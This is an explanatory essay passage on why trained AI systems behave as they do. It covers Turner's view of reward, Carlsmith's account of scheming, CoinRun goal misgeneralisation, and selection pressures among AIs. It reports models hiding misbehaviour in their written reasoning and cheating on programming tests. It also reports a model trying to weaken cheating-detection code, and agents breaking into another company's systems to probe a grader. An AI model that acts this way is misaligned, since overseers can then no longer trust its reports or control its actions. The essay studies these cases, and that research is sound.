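Developers can also look for motives more directly than Muir could, for example by reading the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer. But *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour rather than stop. Retraining can therefore make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence of whether the retraining worked.

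### Reward as a cause of behaviour

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner says he thinks many writers misunderstand what reward does, and proposes replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater". Suppose a developer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever calculations led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later learns how the button works, it needn't want to press the button itself, because its training has strengthened thoughts about rubbish rather than about buttons.

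Turner calls an AI a reward optimizer if it would reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. He argues that selecting an AI for high reward doesn't show that it will become a reward optimizer, because this equally selects for everything that always accompanies reward in training, including reaching the goal. He also cites evolution, which selected for fitness but did not produce animals that aim at it.

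Turner and Pope often worked together, but Turner relies on the comparison with evolution and Pope rejects it. Both can be right, because Turner needs only a counterexample. His argument also gives Yudkowsky and Soares only limited support, because if reward builds habits of thought instead of setting a target, an AI may come to care about something close to what its developers rewarded, as most people come to care about their friends rather than the signals in their brains.

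Turner wrote about this again on his website, TurnTrout, after critics said that cheating by newer models had proved him wrong. He distinguishes two things that people call "reward hacking". In specification gaming, an AI finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem. In reward optimization, it tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake. He says that researchers have seen a lot of specification gaming and almost no reward optimization. He reports that in an Anthropic experiment that gradually led a model towards altering its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

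The line between the two isn't always clear. A commenter on *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* can't tell which category fits a case that involved making a function return a low value. Turner has also withdrawn his 2022 argument that training could not strengthen an AI's thoughts about reward because the AI would know nothing about reward early in training. Language models have read about reward before their reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it unprompted.

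### Three ways to earn the same score

An AI may do well in training because it values what its developers reward, because it values something that goes along with it, or because doing well is a means to another end. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines the last possibility and compares it with the others. In the maze example, the three would look like this:

| What the AI wants | Why it goes to red doors in training | A maze with a blue door and a red ball |
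|---|---|---|
| To reach doors | They are its goal | It goes to the door |
| To reach red things | The doors are red | It goes to the ball |
| Power for itself or other AIs later | Doing well helps it to gain power | It goes wherever suits its plan |

Carlsmith calls the third kind of AI a schemer. A schemer must have goals that extend beyond the current task and must understand that people are training it. He also describes an AI that simply wants reward and would go to whichever object it expected its developers to reward.

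Carlsmith's main reason for concern is that many goals could lead to scheming. If power helps with almost any long-term project, then an AI with almost any long-term goal might do well in training in order to gain power. Far fewer goals would make an AI do well without scheming. But counting goals doesn't tell us how likely training is to produce them, any more than counting possible animals tells us which will evolve. Carlsmith recognises this, and notes that scheming requires extra reasoning, which may lower an AI's score. Training might also keep changing a schemer's goals despite its efforts to protect them.

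His subjective estimate was that scheming had about a 25 per cent chance of occurring if developers used standard methods to train an AI that was somewhat better than human-level, had goals and understood its situation. He thought fairly simple changes to training might reduce the risk.

### What trained systems have done

An early demonstration of the second possibility came from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents usually ran past it to the end of the level. They could still avoid obstacles, but they weren't heading for the coin. Agents trained with the coin moved in a few per cent of levels missed it much less often. The experiment supports both the warning about correlates and the reply that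 developers can correct a mistake they have thought to test for.

In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what a language model learns from cheating. They told the model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a test program stop early and report success, and then trained it on tasks where these tricks earned reward. As the model learned to cheat, it began to behave badly elsewhere. For example, it cooperated with users who had harmful aims, and in 12 per cent of trials it tried to weaken code that researchers would use to detect cheating.

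The researchers then repeated the training with an instruction saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated almost every time it could, but its other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The score and the rewarded trick were the same in both cases, but the model learned something different from them. We therefore couldn't have predicted its later behaviour from the training objective alone. The result also supports Pope's view, since the developers changed what the model learned by adding a short instruction.

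More recent evidence suggests that some AI systems pay close attention to whatever grades them. In August 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, reported on an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Drawing on this and other reports, Lo and Zhao write that much of what roughly 1,200 agents did was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system.

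These agents investigated the grader without being asked to, which counts against picturing them as bundles of simple habits like the squirrel's. But it doesn't show that they wanted a high score for its own sake. They may have treated the score as the definition of the task, or studied the grader because doing so had been rewarded in training. Turner points out that even an AI that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might mean several things, including that it wants to do well. A better test would have an AI choose between getting a high score and doing the task, in many different settings.

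### Natural selection among AI systems

Separately from training, companies choose which AI systems to keep, copy and sell. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that this process meets the conditions for natural selection, because AI systems vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others. These are close to Lewontin's conditions, which don't require exact copies.

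Hendrycks imagines companies giving their AIs different rules. An AI told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it may make more money and attract more imitators. Competition could spread deceptive AIs even if no developer wanted them. He concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, and adds that "they will have no motivation to cooperate with humans".

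Midgley's criticism of Dawkins applies to that last step. If "selfish" describes only what helps a system spread at others' expense, the conclusion may follow from competition, but we can't infer the system's motives from it. An AI could drive its rivals out of the market while wanting only to balance its owner's accounts. It might be just as dangerous in practice, since a system can harm people without wanting to.

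In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that AI development has so far been more like domestication than evolution in the wild. People choose which systems to copy, and they may choose docile ones, as dog breeders often did. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs that reproduced and competed without human supervision could be very dangerous.

Lo and Zhao ask when selection would favour AIs that help people. In their model, an "aligned" copy of an AI spends some of its resources on helping humans, while a "self-directed" copy spends everything on making more copies. Selection doesn't favour helping just because it makes people better off, since rival AIs can share that benefit. But copies that share weights and equipment may all fail together, and people may prefer to restore the ones that have helped them.

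A simplified calculation shows how this can work. Suppose that in nine periods out of ten each self-directed copy becomes three and each aligned copy becomes two. In the tenth, everything fails, and people restore only the aligned copies. If a share f of an AI's copies are aligned, its long-run growth per period is:

(3 − f)^0.9 × f^0.1

With no aligned copies, the AI dies out at the first failure. If all its copies are aligned, it grows by a factor of about 1.87 per period. It grows fastest, by a factor of about 2.17, when 30 per cent are aligned. But if people restored both kinds of copy equally, an AI with no aligned copies would grow fastest, by a factor of about 2.69.

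The benefit of alignment therefore depends on people being able to tell which AIs have helped them, and on AIs continuing to need people to restore them. Lo and Zhao find that selection can undermine both conditions, because people may leave the laborious work of evaluating AIs to others, and AIs may become able to restore themselves. Even when selection preserves some alignment, it may not preserve enough for humans to survive. These results come from a model, and nobody has yet measured such effects in real populations of AIs.

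Lo and Zhao don't assume that an AI thinks about human welfare. An aligned copy might help because it values people, out of a habit that its training rewarded, or only until it can restore itself. All three kinds of copy will spread at the same rate if they give the same help and give up the same amount to provide it.
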